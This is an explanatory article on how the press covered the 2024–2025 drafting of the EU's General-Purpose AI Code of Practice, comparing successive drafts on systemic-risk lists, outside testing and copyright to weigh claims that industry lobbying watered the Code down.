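# How the press covered the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the claims that industry captured it

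## What the Code is and how the drafting was organised

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that build large AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT or Gemini. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, chose the experts, organised the drafting and now supervises the companies. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are meant for all these companies, while its third chapter, on safety and security, is meant only for the few with the most advanced models.

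The Code supplements the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which states each duty of model providers in a few lines and leaves the detail to later documents. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that the Code's first three drafts failed to satisfy the interested parties and that the final version drew mixed reactions. Much of the press coverage focused on the suspicion that the companies had shaped the rules for their own conduct.

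### What the AI Act asks of model providers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, sets out four duties for every provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give downstream providers, the companies that build products on its model, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of its training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

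Systemic risk is the Act's name for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, including harm to public health, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 adds duties for providers of these models. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which invited outsiders to take part in the drafting, lists them: evaluate the model and attack it to find its weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

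None of this tells an engineer which tests to run, or which risks to test for. That was the drafters' job.

### What a company gains by signing

A provider may rely on a code of practice to show that it meets its duties until a harmonised standard replaces the code. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Code has less legal effect than a harmonised standard, because a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law, while one that follows the Code is not.

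Companies that sign the Code get easier treatment. The European Commission (2025) told prospective signatories that it would focus its enforcement on whether they kept to the Code, and that they would benefit from "increased trust". It would treat a company that had not carried out every commitment on the day it signed as acting in good faith. Companies that don't sign have to report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory can withdraw at any time. It can also opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the benefit for that part of the law.

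The European Commission has maintained, correctly as a matter of law, that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. But it expects companies that do not sign to compare their own measures with the Code, so they also had reason to care about the wording. The stakes rose on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

The arrangement also put pressure on both sides to compromise. A code that no large provider signed would have been of little use to the AI Office, and the companies could see that. But if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, Article 56, which governs codes of practice, allowed the Commission to write common rules that no company could decline. Because each side had a lawful reason to give ground, any single concession in the drafts is weak evidence of improper influence.

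Once the text was final, the AI Office and the AI Board, which has one representative per member state, had to assess whether it adequately covered the Act's duties. The original Act also let the Commission approve a code by implementing act, giving it "general validity" across the EU. Marcelin and Apraxine note that a committee of national experts could have blocked this by qualified majority. Legislators have since removed the approval step. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that codes have limited legal effect, so they do not strictly need an act of approval, and that providers should be able to rely on a code that has passed the adequacy assessment.

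### How the drafting worked

The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force. It published the call for participants together with a public consultation, which drew more than 430 responses and provided material for the first draft. Stieffatre's *European Commission launches a consultation*, a short item for the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, reported little beyond the Commission's announcement.

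Applicants had until 25 August to apply, and the conditions differed by group. A model provider had to operate in the EU or be taking genuine steps towards doing so. Academics and independent experts needed a record of relevant work but could live anywhere. A campaign group or rightsholders' organisation had to have a presence in the EU, a legitimate interest in the subject, and a claim to represent a wider group. The AI Office advised organisations that spoke only for themselves to work through a body representing their interest. These rules excluded an American civil-liberties group without a European office but allowed an American AI company preparing to enter the European market to take part.

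Everyone admitted belonged to the plenary, which met online. Nearly 1,000 people attended its first session. Members could join any of four working groups:

- transparency and copyright;
- identifying and assessing systemic risks;
- technical measures to reduce those risks, including cybersecurity;
- risk management inside the companies, including the reporting of incidents.

Chairs and vice-chairs led the groups and wrote the drafts. The AI Office selected these 13 people from volunteers, and its criteria excluded anyone with a financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. They worked unpaid, on top of their ordinary jobs. Their main task, according to the call, was to "synthesise" participants' submissions. The AI Office also expected to hire a contractor for logistics and administration, including the consolidation of inputs. Whoever condenses several hundred submissions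 has some say in which points the chairs notice.

A drafting round went roughly as follows. The chairs released a draft, and the working groups met to discuss it. At these meetings, participants could speak, put questions to the chairs and answer polls. They then sent written comments, normally within two weeks. The first draft received 354 submissions, according to the European Commission. The chairs also met the model providers in separate workshops, which other participants could not attend, and reported to the AI Board and to members of the European Parliament. Then they rewrote the text.

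The European Commission's final count was more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Its press release on the day the Code was published, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), put the number of stakeholders at "over 1,000", so the count evidently depends on who is included.

The AI Office wrote the template for the public summary of training data itself, separately from the Code but while the Code was being drafted. According to the European Commission's page on the drafting process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants saw preliminary ideas for the template and could comment on them until 31 January 2025. Rightsholders who wanted to know which works had gone into a model therefore had to press their case on both the Code and the template.

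The main dates:

- **30 July 2024:** the AI Office opens the call and the consultation.
- **30 September 2024:** first plenary.
- **23 October 2024:** first provider workshop.
- **14 November 2024:** first draft, with comments due by 28 November.
- **19 December 2024:** second draft.
- **Week of 20 January 2025:** provider workshops on the second draft.
- **11 March 2025:** third draft, with comments due by 30 March.
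- **2 May 2025:** the Act's deadline for a finished code passes without one.
- **10 July 2025:** the Commission publishes the final Code.
- **1 August 2025:** the AI Office and the AI Board publish their assessment of its adequacy.
- **2 August 2025:** the Act's duties for model providers begin to apply.

### Who may "participate" and who may "support"

Any complaint about unequal access has to take account of Article 56(3) of the AI Act. It allows the AI Office to invite all model providers, along with national authorities, "to participate in the drawing-up of codes of practice", while civil society organisations, industry, academia, downstream providers and independent experts "may support the process". The difference in verbs looks deliberate. Recital 116 in the Act's preamble, as published by the European Commission, makes a similar distinction. Under it, the AI Office could invite all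 providers and could consult civil society "where appropriate".

So the law itself put the companies in a separate class, and the AI Office was open about this. In its call, before the drafting began, it announced workshops for providers in addition to their seats in the plenary, because they were the Code's "main addressees". This reasoning has some merit, since only model providers can sign the Code, only they have to carry out its measures, and they know best which measures their systems can accommodate.

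Still, the paragraph only partly supports a defence of the process. Both of its sentences use "may", so the Act permitted a special role for the companies but did not require closed meetings. The chairs could have met campaigners and authors' groups on the same terms, and by the third draft they were planning something similar. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) mentions additional workshops for civil society and downstream industry. The paragraph also doesn't specify who may see a draft before the others. In one respect, the AI Office gave the supporters a larger role than the text required, since independent experts, whom the Act names only in that group, wrote the Code.

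The AI Office offered one safeguard to those outside the provider workshops, which was minutes. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) described the arrangements in advance. The discussion would take place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not attribute it to a speaker, and the AI Office would circulate "high-level" minutes to the whole plenary. Readers of such minutes could learn which topics came up, but would find it much harder to learn which company had asked for what. The workshop took place three weeks before the first draft appeared. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) lists two foundations for that draft, the public consultation and the workshop with providers.

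### Three claims inside "industry capture"

Industry capture means that regulated companies gained so much influence over a rule that it serves them rather than the public. Coverage of the Code often used the phrase to make three claims at once: that the companies had access others lacked, that the text became weaker, and that the access caused the weakening. Either of the first two can be true without the other, and both can be true even if the third is false.

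Unequal access is the easiest claim to check. A reporter needs the invitation lists, the meeting dates, and the date each group received each draft. The Act and the call already establish that the companies had their own workshops, so only evidence of further access would be new, such as private previews of a draft or workshops whose minutes never reached the plenary. Alexander Peukert, the law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright, published the date, place, organisation and subject of each of his meetings online in Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*. Comparable lists from the other 12 chairs, and from the officials who worked with them, would do much to settle who met whom.

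Critics said the Code was watered down, meaning that a firm duty in one draft became softer or optional in the next. Comparing the drafts duty by duty can test this claim, but the chairs reorganised the document between drafts, so a duty that disappears from one place may reappear in another. The Commission also held that the Code may not go beyond the Act, so some cuts may have removed things the Act never required. A critic can regret such a cut, but it does not show that the Code falls short of the law.

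Causation is much harder to show. It requires a company's request on the record, a later change that matches it, and some reason to rule out the many other explanations. Academics or member states may have asked for the same thing, or the chairs may have changed their minds. Marcelin and Apraxine also describe a Commission that had turned towards competitiveness and simpler rules by the spring of 2025, while the Code still had to put into effect a law from its previous term. That shift could have softened a draft without any company's involvement. Minutes without names do little to distinguish between these explanations. Written submissions, officials' comments on successive drafts, and testimony from the chairs would help far more.

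To call a change capture, a critic must show both that companies caused it and that it served them at the public's expense. A company may object to a measure because it would not work, and a chair who drops the measure for that reason is using the consultation properly. Whether the change came at the public's expense depends on what the clause required and who lost by its removal.

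## July 2024 to February 2025: the first two drafts and the companies' complaints

In its first months, the Code made news when the Commission published something about it, and most reporters added little to what the Commission had written. In January and February 2025, companies publicly attacked the second draft, complaining that the chairs wanted too much from them. This led outlets to cover the drafting as a dispute rather than a consultation.

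### Coverage that followed the Commission's calendar

Early press coverage closely followed the European Commission's own announcements. The opening of EUbusiness' *Brussels consults on Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* follows the press release that opened the consultation on 30 July 2024, the Commission's *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024), almost sentence for sentence, but changes "the Commission invites" to "the EU executive is inviting". EU Reporter (2024) covered the first plenary in the same way at the end of September, including the reminder that only people who had signed up by 25 August could attend.

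In Euronews, Kroet (2024), *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*, also started from a Commission statement, the one that named the chairs. The report introduced three of them: Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner; Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament now at Stanford; and Rishi Bommasani, also of Stanford. But Kroet added that three members of the Parliament, a conservative, a liberal and a Green, had written to the Commission the week before to ask how it was choosing the chairs and how anyone could write an adequate code in so little time. The Commission had not yet replied. The letter was an early public expression of doubt about the process, and it concerned the Commission's conduct rather than the companies'.

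MLex, a subscription news service on regulation, wrote for the people who would have to comply. On the day of the plenary, Bertuzzi (2024) called the Code "a key compliance tool" for companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta in *Leaders on EU's AI code of practice named as work kicks off*. When the Commission published the first draft, MLex ran a short notice, *Draft of EU General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice published by Commission*, and a separate report, *AI model providers get initial list of systemic risks*, which opened by naming Mistral AI, Meta and Anthropic. Policy analysts were similarly calm. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, introduced the first draft as product-safety regulation and explained how such codes relate to technical standards.

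### Which risks providers had to assess

The European Commission's 36-page *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out on 14 November. The chairs called it "light in detail" and printed open questions beside many of the measures. After comments closed, they had three weeks before the second draft came out on 19 December.

The chairs warned in the opening pages of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a passage might be unchanged only because they had not got to it yet, and that a change might not survive into the final text. Comparing the first two drafts therefore shows the direction the chairs were taking, but not what they had settled.

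The first draft required providers of the most advanced models to treat six things as systemic risks: offensive hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; the use of models to automate AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Providers could choose to identify others, and the chairs' examples included major accidents and mass surveillance.

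In the second draft the chairs set out two lists. Signatories had to assess five selected risks:

- large-scale cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- large-scale, harmful manipulation, such as election interference;
- large-scale, illegal discrimination;
- loss of human oversight, which now included automated AI research.

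Then came "additional risks for consideration", which signatories had only to consider when they looked for further systemic risks:

- failures of infrastructure and systems, such as major accidents or a whole sector's reliance on a few models;
- harms to fundamental rights, such as surveillance, privacy infringements, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent;
- any other large-scale harm, for instance to public health, democratic processes, the economy or the environment.

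For every systemic risk a provider identified, it had to define tiers of severity, including one it would regard as unacceptable, describe the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when its models might reach each tier. The five selected risks went through this procedure automatically, while an additional risk did so only if the provider considered it and concluded that it was systemic. The chairs published the criteria they had used to choose the five, such as how fast a harm spreads and whether it can be reversed, but signatories were free to ignore them.

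Judging by the wording, the split was mostly not a weakening. The first draft already had a mandatory list and a set of optional examples, and the move from "may identify" to "commit to considering" made the optional part slightly firmer. But the second draft covered some subjects more narrowly. The first draft's entry on manipulation named disinformation, misinformation and loss of trust in the media, whereas the second's concentrated on sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. The chairs also removed deliberate misuse from the entry on discrimination. In November they had asked how the Code should handle AI-generated abuse images, and in December they added these images to the list for consideration.

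In a note on this part of the second draft, the AI Office said the lists might belong in its own guidelines, because every provider has to interpret "systemic risk" in the same way, whether or not it signs the code. Moving the lists would have given them a wider reach, but the chairs would no longer have controlled them.

### Outside testing before release

Under the first draft, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or suitable third parties. The chairs followed this rule with several questions, including when such testing would be counterproductive and who counted as a suitable tester in such a young industry.

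By December, the requirement for outside assessment was considerably narrower. A provider would need qualified outside assessors for a given risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to do the assessment itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could test in-house and explain why. It could also disagree with the assessors if it recorded the disagreement. The provider would decide for itself whether the conditions applied and explain its decision in a report to the AI Office.

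According to the chairs, providers "in particular" had objected that there were few competent assessors, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure could become a system of official approval before release. Other participants had asked for mandatory testing. The chairs wrote that they had limited the cases, kept the exceptions and made the safety report due only at deployment "to address these concerns". Under the first draft, the AI Office would have received that report before the provider decided to release the model.

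The public text documents a request from companies and a change that matches it, which is evidence of influence. It is weaker evidence of capture, because the chairs recorded both sides of the argument, gave reasons, and kept a duty that some respondents wanted to make entirely voluntary. They also strengthened other parts of the same commitment. Providers of closed models would have to give outside researchers legal protection for good-faith testing after release, and one proposed indicator of compliance was access within 30 days of a request. Providers would also have to check at least every six months, rather than annually as in the first draft, whether their safety policies were adequate.

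After complaints from unnamed respondents, the chairs also dropped a requirement that a company's safety report for the AI Office be the same document the company used for its own decisions. The respondents argued that this was onerous and that legal departments might start vetting staff research into systemic risks before it began. The objection is plausible, since people write less frankly when they know a regulator will read their work. But without the requirement, the AI Office could no longer be sure of seeing what the managers saw. The chairs instead required providers to include the reasoning and information behind a decision to release a model.

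### Copyright

Both drafts required the crawlers that providers use to collect web pages to obey robots.txt, a file that specifies which parts of a website automated programs should leave alone. On other points, the second draft was sometimes stricter than the first and sometimes more lenient.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Access to protected works | Ensure that it is lawful | Make reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure that it is lawful |
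| Piracy sites | Take reasonable measures to exclude pirated sources, for example sites on the Commission's watch list | Take reasonable and proportionate measures to exclude widely known sites that infringe on a commercial scale |
| Sites that block a training crawler | Make sure this does not hurt their visibility in the provider's own search engine | Encouragement to do the same |
| Common standards for opt-outs | Join talks when the Commission invites | Encouragement to take part voluntarily |
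| Datasets from third parties | Reasonable checks before signing a contract | Seek assurances and, where these fall short, examine random samples |
| Output that copies training works | Reasonable measures, with encouragement to avoid overfitting | Best efforts to prevent overfitting |
| Complaints from rightsholders | Encouragement to name a contact and accept complaints | Commitment to do both, though small companies need not accept complaints |

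Overfitting, in which a model learns some of its training examples so closely that it can reproduce them, became one of the companies' main grievances. *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a post on the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's blog, reports that large providers complained that the term was too vague and that some overfitting is necessary for a model to perform properly. The first draft had mentioned overfitting by name, but only to encourage providers to avoid it, although the post describes the point as new in the second draft and "not explicitly mentioned" in the first.

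Rightsholders could also object to parts of the second draft. Websites that block AI crawlers may fear losing their place in search results, and the draft turned a firm commitment on this point into an encouragement. NEMO's *Second draft of AI Code of Practice*, from a European network of museums, listed the new obligations and then pointed to "notable caveats", without welcoming anything outright. The first draft had also required providers to tell the AI Office, on request, about their authorisations to use protected content. The second draft removed that clause from the copyright section but retained parts of it in the documentation that providers had to keep for the authorities.

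### The companies object in public

In early January 2025, while the chairs were still taking comments on the second draft, eight digital-sector lobby groups sent the Commission a joint statement arguing that the Code would add requirements "of a political or legislative nature" that the AI Act did not provide for. Stieffatre (2025) recalled that statement in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*, an Agence Europe report on a sharper attack from Meta. On 4 February, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of international affairs, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" at a company event in Brussels, a remark Stieffatre credited to Bloomberg. Kaplan also said that the Code put "unnecessary hurdles" in the way of Western open-source models.

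Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, told Politico that the draft was a "step in the wrong direction" at a critical time for Europe's competitiveness. According to Turner's account of the interview in *EU’s AI Rules Facing Big Tech Backlash Ahead of Paris Summit*, a report for the trade site DIGIT, Walker objected to the provisions on copyright and third-party testing as redundant or too demanding. He also hinted that Google's signature might depend on discussions at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February.

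A speech and an interview therefore supplied much of that month's news, and the statements changed as outlets repeated them. In Turner's account, Kaplan said that Meta would not sign the Code "in its current form". PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Push Back at a Crucial Time*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Meta had refused to sign. The missing condition mattered because nobody could sign the second draft, and its drafters expected "significant updates". Refusing that text was a negotiating position, with several weeks left to improve the terms.

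Around the summit, the press began to cover the Code as part of a wider dispute between the United States and the EU. Turner noted that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, wanted to use the summit to present Europe as a good place to do business. GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* reported Kaplan's and Walker's remarks alongside the speech US Vice-President JD Vance gave in Paris on 11 February.

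CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* urged readers outside Europe to pay attention, because "the real fight" over the AI Act was now the drafting of the Code. In *Navigating Europe's AI Code of Practice Before the Clock Runs Out*, Bologa (2025) thought the second draft might bury innovation "under a fresh pile of mandates".

The third draft was due in the week of 17 February but slipped by at least a month. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), an analysis on AI-Regulation.com, gives the official explanation that the chairs wanted to take proper account of the feedback and make the text legally robust. PYMNTS reported that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, believed pressure from the technology industry had caused the delay. Both explanations can be true, since the companies had supplied some of the feedback.

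When companies threatened in February 2025 to stay out of the Code, the Commission officials they were talking to already wanted simpler and lighter rules. The Commission had announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. The Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 24 February 2025* (2025) reported that the director of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, had indicated that a planned package of simpler digital rules would cover the AI Act. A Commission spokesperson could not confirm whether the Act would be reopened. The Commission also announced that Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president in charge of technology, would update a panel in Paris on the Code.

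### How well the objections fitted the text

Neither Turner nor Stieffatre compared the companies' objections with the draft. Turner repeated Walker's view that the provision on third-party testing was too demanding, but did not mention the provision's conditions and exceptions. A reader could easily have concluded that the draft required outside testing of every advanced model before release.

The companies' broadest complaint was that the chairs had gone beyond the AI Act. They had an arguable case on outside testing, because Article 55 requires testing but doesn't mention outside assessors. The chairs relied on their interpretation of Recital 114, but recitals only help to interpret a law and do not create duties. The companies' case was weaker on copyright, because Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law as a whole. It can at least naturally be read to cover measures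 against output that copies protected works.

Calling the testing measure "unworkable" is harder to defend. The providers worried about a shortage of assessors, and the chairs had dealt with that by allowing in-house tests when a search for assessors failed. The objection to the term "overfitting" was stronger. The chairs had asked only for best efforts to prevent overfitting, and only as a way to prevent infringing copies. But if some overfitting is normal, a developer who promises to prevent it cannot be sure what counts as a breach, and in March the chairs dropped the word.

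Kaplan's remark about open-source models also had some merit. The chairs accepted an open release as one way to give researchers the access that the Code required. But they required every provider of a generative model to forbid copyright-infringing uses in its terms, with no exception for open-source licences. Such a clause fits awkwardly with a licence that leaves people free to use and modify a model.

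*The AI Act's GPAI Code* questions a premise shared by the companies, which said that the Code must not exceed the Act, and civil society groups, which wanted stronger measures such as mandatory external assessment. It argues that a voluntary code can contain promises beyond the legal minimum, provided that the Commission does not enforce them like legal duties. Among other things, it suggests a "firewall" between these promises and the commitments that reflect the Act's requirements. Without one, the companies' caution was reasonable, because the Commission can take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. The article concedes that a firewall would do little to resolve disputes about what the Act itself requires, and external assessment was the subject of one such dispute.

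### Benifei's briefing to MEPs

On 17 February Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who co-chaired the Parliament's working group on the AI Act, briefed the internal market committee on the second draft. His complaint was the opposite of Meta's. Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align* quoted "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data and about how much of that information downstream providers would get. The Advertising Information Group's newsletter for the advertising industry reported more of the briefing. Benifei acknowledged that the list of risks had a clearer structure, but saw no mandatory assessment of effects on fundamental rights or the environment. He said that the definition of serious incidents did not fully match the Act's, and that there were questions about whether the draft met data-protection authorities' requirements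 for proving that data processing is lawful.

The text of the second draft supports several of these points. The Act lists four kinds of serious incident, one of which is a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. In the draft, signatories promised to concentrate on incidents that are easier to identify, and the chairs named the other three kinds: death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, and damage to property or the environment. The draft mentioned environmental harm as a systemic risk only in the catch-all entry of its list of risks to consider. Benifei's point about fundamental rights needs a qualification, because the five risks that every signatory had to assess included illegal discrimination, though not privacy or surveillance.

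The concern about training data also had a basis. Downstream providers would receive a list of the ways a company had gathered its data, and a general description of the data and how the company had processed it. Only the authorities, on request, would learn how much data came from each source or how the company had handled copyrighted and personal material.

Kaplan argued that the second draft went beyond the AI Act, while Benifei argued that it fell short of the Act. Bloomberg reported Kaplan's criticism, and the trade press and then American commentators repeated it. Benifei's criticism appeared in a subscription bulletin and an advertising newsletter.

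## March and April 2025: the third draft and the charge that it was watered down

The chairs released their third draft on 11 March 2025, about three weeks later than the AI Office had first planned. The law firm Slaughter and May called it "late but finally here". The chairs also set up a website with an explainer and answers to common questions. The European Commission still expected a finished Code in May.

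The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has two commitments for every model provider, one on documentation and one on copyright, and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk, down from 19 in December. The chairs also dropped every "key performance indicator", the targets they had attached to many measures, such as giving outside researchers access to a model within 30 days of a request. They explained that some participants had mistaken the indicators for obligations, and that companies could have gamed some of them by meeting the target while missing its purpose. The final Code has no indicators either. The chairs had called the December indicators preliminary, and they moved the substance of some into the measures themselves, though a regulator does lose something when numbers are removed from a rulebook.

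Under most of the safety commitments, the chairs described what they had changed since the December draft and often identified whose complaints had prompted the changes. Readers can use these notes and the two drafts to check, clause by clause, whether the code was watered down.

### Six passages, December and March

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" is one of five risks that every signatory must assess | "Risk to non-discrimination" is an example on the list of other risks |
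| The list of other risks | Signatories "commit to considering" them | Signatories consider them "as appropriate" |
| Datasets from third parties | Reasonable and proportionate efforts to get assurances of compliance with copyright law | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether the crawlers obeyed robots.txt |
| Summary of the copyright policy | Signatories commit to publishing it | Signatories "are encouraged" to publish it |
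| Outside assessment before release | "Limited to a subset of the systemic risks identified" | "For all systemic risks identified", with exceptions for models no riskier than existing ones |
| Safety frameworks and reports | Signatories publish them, with redactions | Signatories publish them only where this is necessary to assess and reduce risk |

The first row drew most of the criticism. In March the mandatory list had four entries: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each, a provider had to define measurable tiers of risk, including one it would treat as unacceptable. For risks on the other list, the tiers were now optional, even if the provider decided that the risk was systemic.

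Most critics called the risks on that second list voluntary, which is not quite accurate. Signatories had to add such a risk to their assessment if they could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it and if it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities, but each company judged for itself whether a risk met both conditions. The chairs encouraged the critics' reading by describing the list as risks that "providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

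Many critics also missed that only discrimination moved to the list of other risks in March. Privacy, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent had been there since December. The chairs also narrowed the entry on manipulation. In December it had covered threats to democratic values, such as election interference. In March it covered distorting people's behaviour, especially over several turns of conversation, so that they make seriously harmful decisions.

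The chairs credited "stakeholder feedback" for renaming one risk and for making the tiers optional. They did not say who had wanted discrimination off the mandatory list, writing only that the demoted risks "were found to be better addressed" by other laws. A later investigation found identical lobbying text on discrimination from Google and Microsoft.

Other parts of the same draft strengthened protections for fundamental rights. In December the chairs had already counted breaches of fundamental-rights law as serious incidents, but had let signatories concentrate on kinds that were easier to identify. After complaints, they dropped that passage and set a 15-day deadline for reporting such a breach. They also extended the time companies must keep the records from 12 months to 36. The campaigners and legislators who wrote to the Commission that spring did not mention these changes.

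#### Copyright checks on other people's data

Phrases such as "reasonable measures" and "best efforts", which some early reports cited as signs that the third draft had been softened, were already common in the European Commission's second draft. AI companies often train on datasets collected by others, and the second draft's measure on such third-party data had "reasonable efforts" in its title.

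The March draft weakened the commitment on private datasets more than the phrase "reasonable efforts" suggests, because the chairs narrowed what a company would check. Under the December text, a company acquiring such a dataset would seek assurances about the material's copyright status, whether the collector had lawful access to it and whether the use fell within the exceptions in copyright law. It would then judge whether the answers were plausible, and test random samples if they fell short. Under the March text, it would try to find out only whether the collector's crawlers had obeyed robots.txt. If a supplier had scraped novels from a pirate site that put no restrictions on crawlers, the March check would not reveal the problem, though a company following the December text might discover it.

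The other copyright changes tightened some commitments and loosened others. Signatories would now promise outright not to get around paywalls, where December's draft had asked for reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access. Small companies lost their exemption from accepting complaints, though any company could refuse complaints that were plainly unfounded or excessive. The duty to keep crawlers away from pirate sites now covered only sites that European courts or authorities had recognised as such. Instead of "best efforts" to prevent overfitting, signatories would make reasonable efforts to stop a model memorising works so closely that it repeatedly produced infringing copies. The chairs also exempted open-source models from the duty to ban infringing uses in their terms, which removed one of the clauses behind Meta's complaints about open models.

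#### Outside evaluation

On outside evaluation, the chairs moved towards the campaigners' position. The December draft had required outside assessors only in limited cases, but the March draft required them for every systemic risk the provider had identified, unless the provider qualified for an exemption. To qualify, its model had to derive from one that had already passed, or be at least as safe as another model on the market. A model met the second test only if the provider foresaw no new risk scenarios and the model had no additional capabilities and no higher scores on the relevant benchmarks. A new model that outperformed all its predecessors would have struggled to meet those conditions.

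A company that searched and found no suitable assessor could still go ahead, but it now had to count the missing assessment as an additional uncertainty when judging whether the risk was acceptable. In December, it only had to explain why the assessment was missing.

The draft also included concessions to companies. The duty would not start until 2 November 2025, because providers had again argued that there were too few competent assessors, and a company could reject assessors who would not protect its trade secrets. A company could also use any model released before 2 May 2025 as its safety benchmark, even if that model had not gone through the Code's procedures. Even so, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group and one of the draft's sharpest critics, welcomed the stronger requirement. Slaughter and May reported that technology industry bodies called it "burdensome".

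#### Publication and paperwork

The chairs defended reducing the publication commitments as a better fit with the AI Act. That is a fair point, because Article 55 lists no duty to publish. But the chairs also described publishing such documents as already common practice in the industry, so the change freed companies from a commitment to publish while saving them little work.

The change that most directly matched a request was in a less noticed passage. Many participants, "in particular providers", had objected that regular checks on a company's safety framework would create paperwork without making anything safer. The chairs replaced one of the two checks, on whether the company was following its framework, with updates to the safety report when circumstances changed. They reduced the other, on whether the framework was adequate, from every six months to once a year, as in the first draft,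 or sooner after a significant change. This concession is good evidence that companies influenced the text, though the objection is reasonable and the chairs made it public themselves.

### One text, several descriptions

The European Commission said the third draft had a "more streamlined structure with refined commitments and measures". The technology site TechCrunch called it "gentler guidance for Big AI". That description fits the copyright section, the list of risks and the paperwork requirements, but not the rules on outside evaluation or incident reporting.

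In *EU softens AI copyright rules*, CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, presented the copyright changes as practical and proportionate and wrote that developers were "no longer expected to perform exhaustive copyright checks". Developers had never been expected to perform them. The December draft included a sentence expressly ruling out any duty to check a dataset work by work, and the chairs kept it in March.

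ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported that reactions were "very mixed", with several campaign groups accusing the Commission of giving in to the big technology companies and the companies still finding the Code too restrictive.

Two weeks later, a letter from the people who had negotiated the AI Act gave the press a political story. DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025) repeated a report in the newspaper De Volkskrant that companies such as those behind ChatGPT and Copilot would no longer have to test their systems for discriminatory or racist content. This overstated the loss, because the December draft's entry on discrimination concerned illegal discrimination on a large scale, such as in automated decisions about many people, and excluded lawful expression and deliberate misuse. DutchNews also attributed a "change of heart" to the Commission, although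 the chairs had written the draft.

The Italian news agency ANSA (2025) reported that the legislators had criticised the text as too unbalanced in favour of Big Tech. Eunews (2025) reported that the "four majority groups" in the Parliament had expressed concern about watering down in favour of high-tech giants. The letter does not mention Big Tech, lobbying or the influence of companies, and it came from individual negotiators belonging to four political groups, not from the groups themselves. The negotiators complained that the chairs had rewritten the law, and some outlets turned this into a complaint about who had benefited.

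### The negotiators' letter

Eight people signed it. The first was Benifei, the Parliament's rapporteur on the Act. The others were Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the member states as a Spanish minister; sitting members of the European Parliament Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn, Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky; and former members Deirdre Clune and Petar Vitanov. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentioned "seven MEPs", which is the right number of Parliament negotiators if the two former members are included, but leaves out Artigas. It also called the draft the "third and final version", although another round of drafting was still to come.

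Accounts also differ on the date. Agence Europe reported that the signatories had sent the letter at the end of the previous week. MLex (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’*) and Fortune (Meyer, 2025, *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*) both gave Tuesday 25 March. Fortune credited the Financial Times with the story and printed the letter in full.

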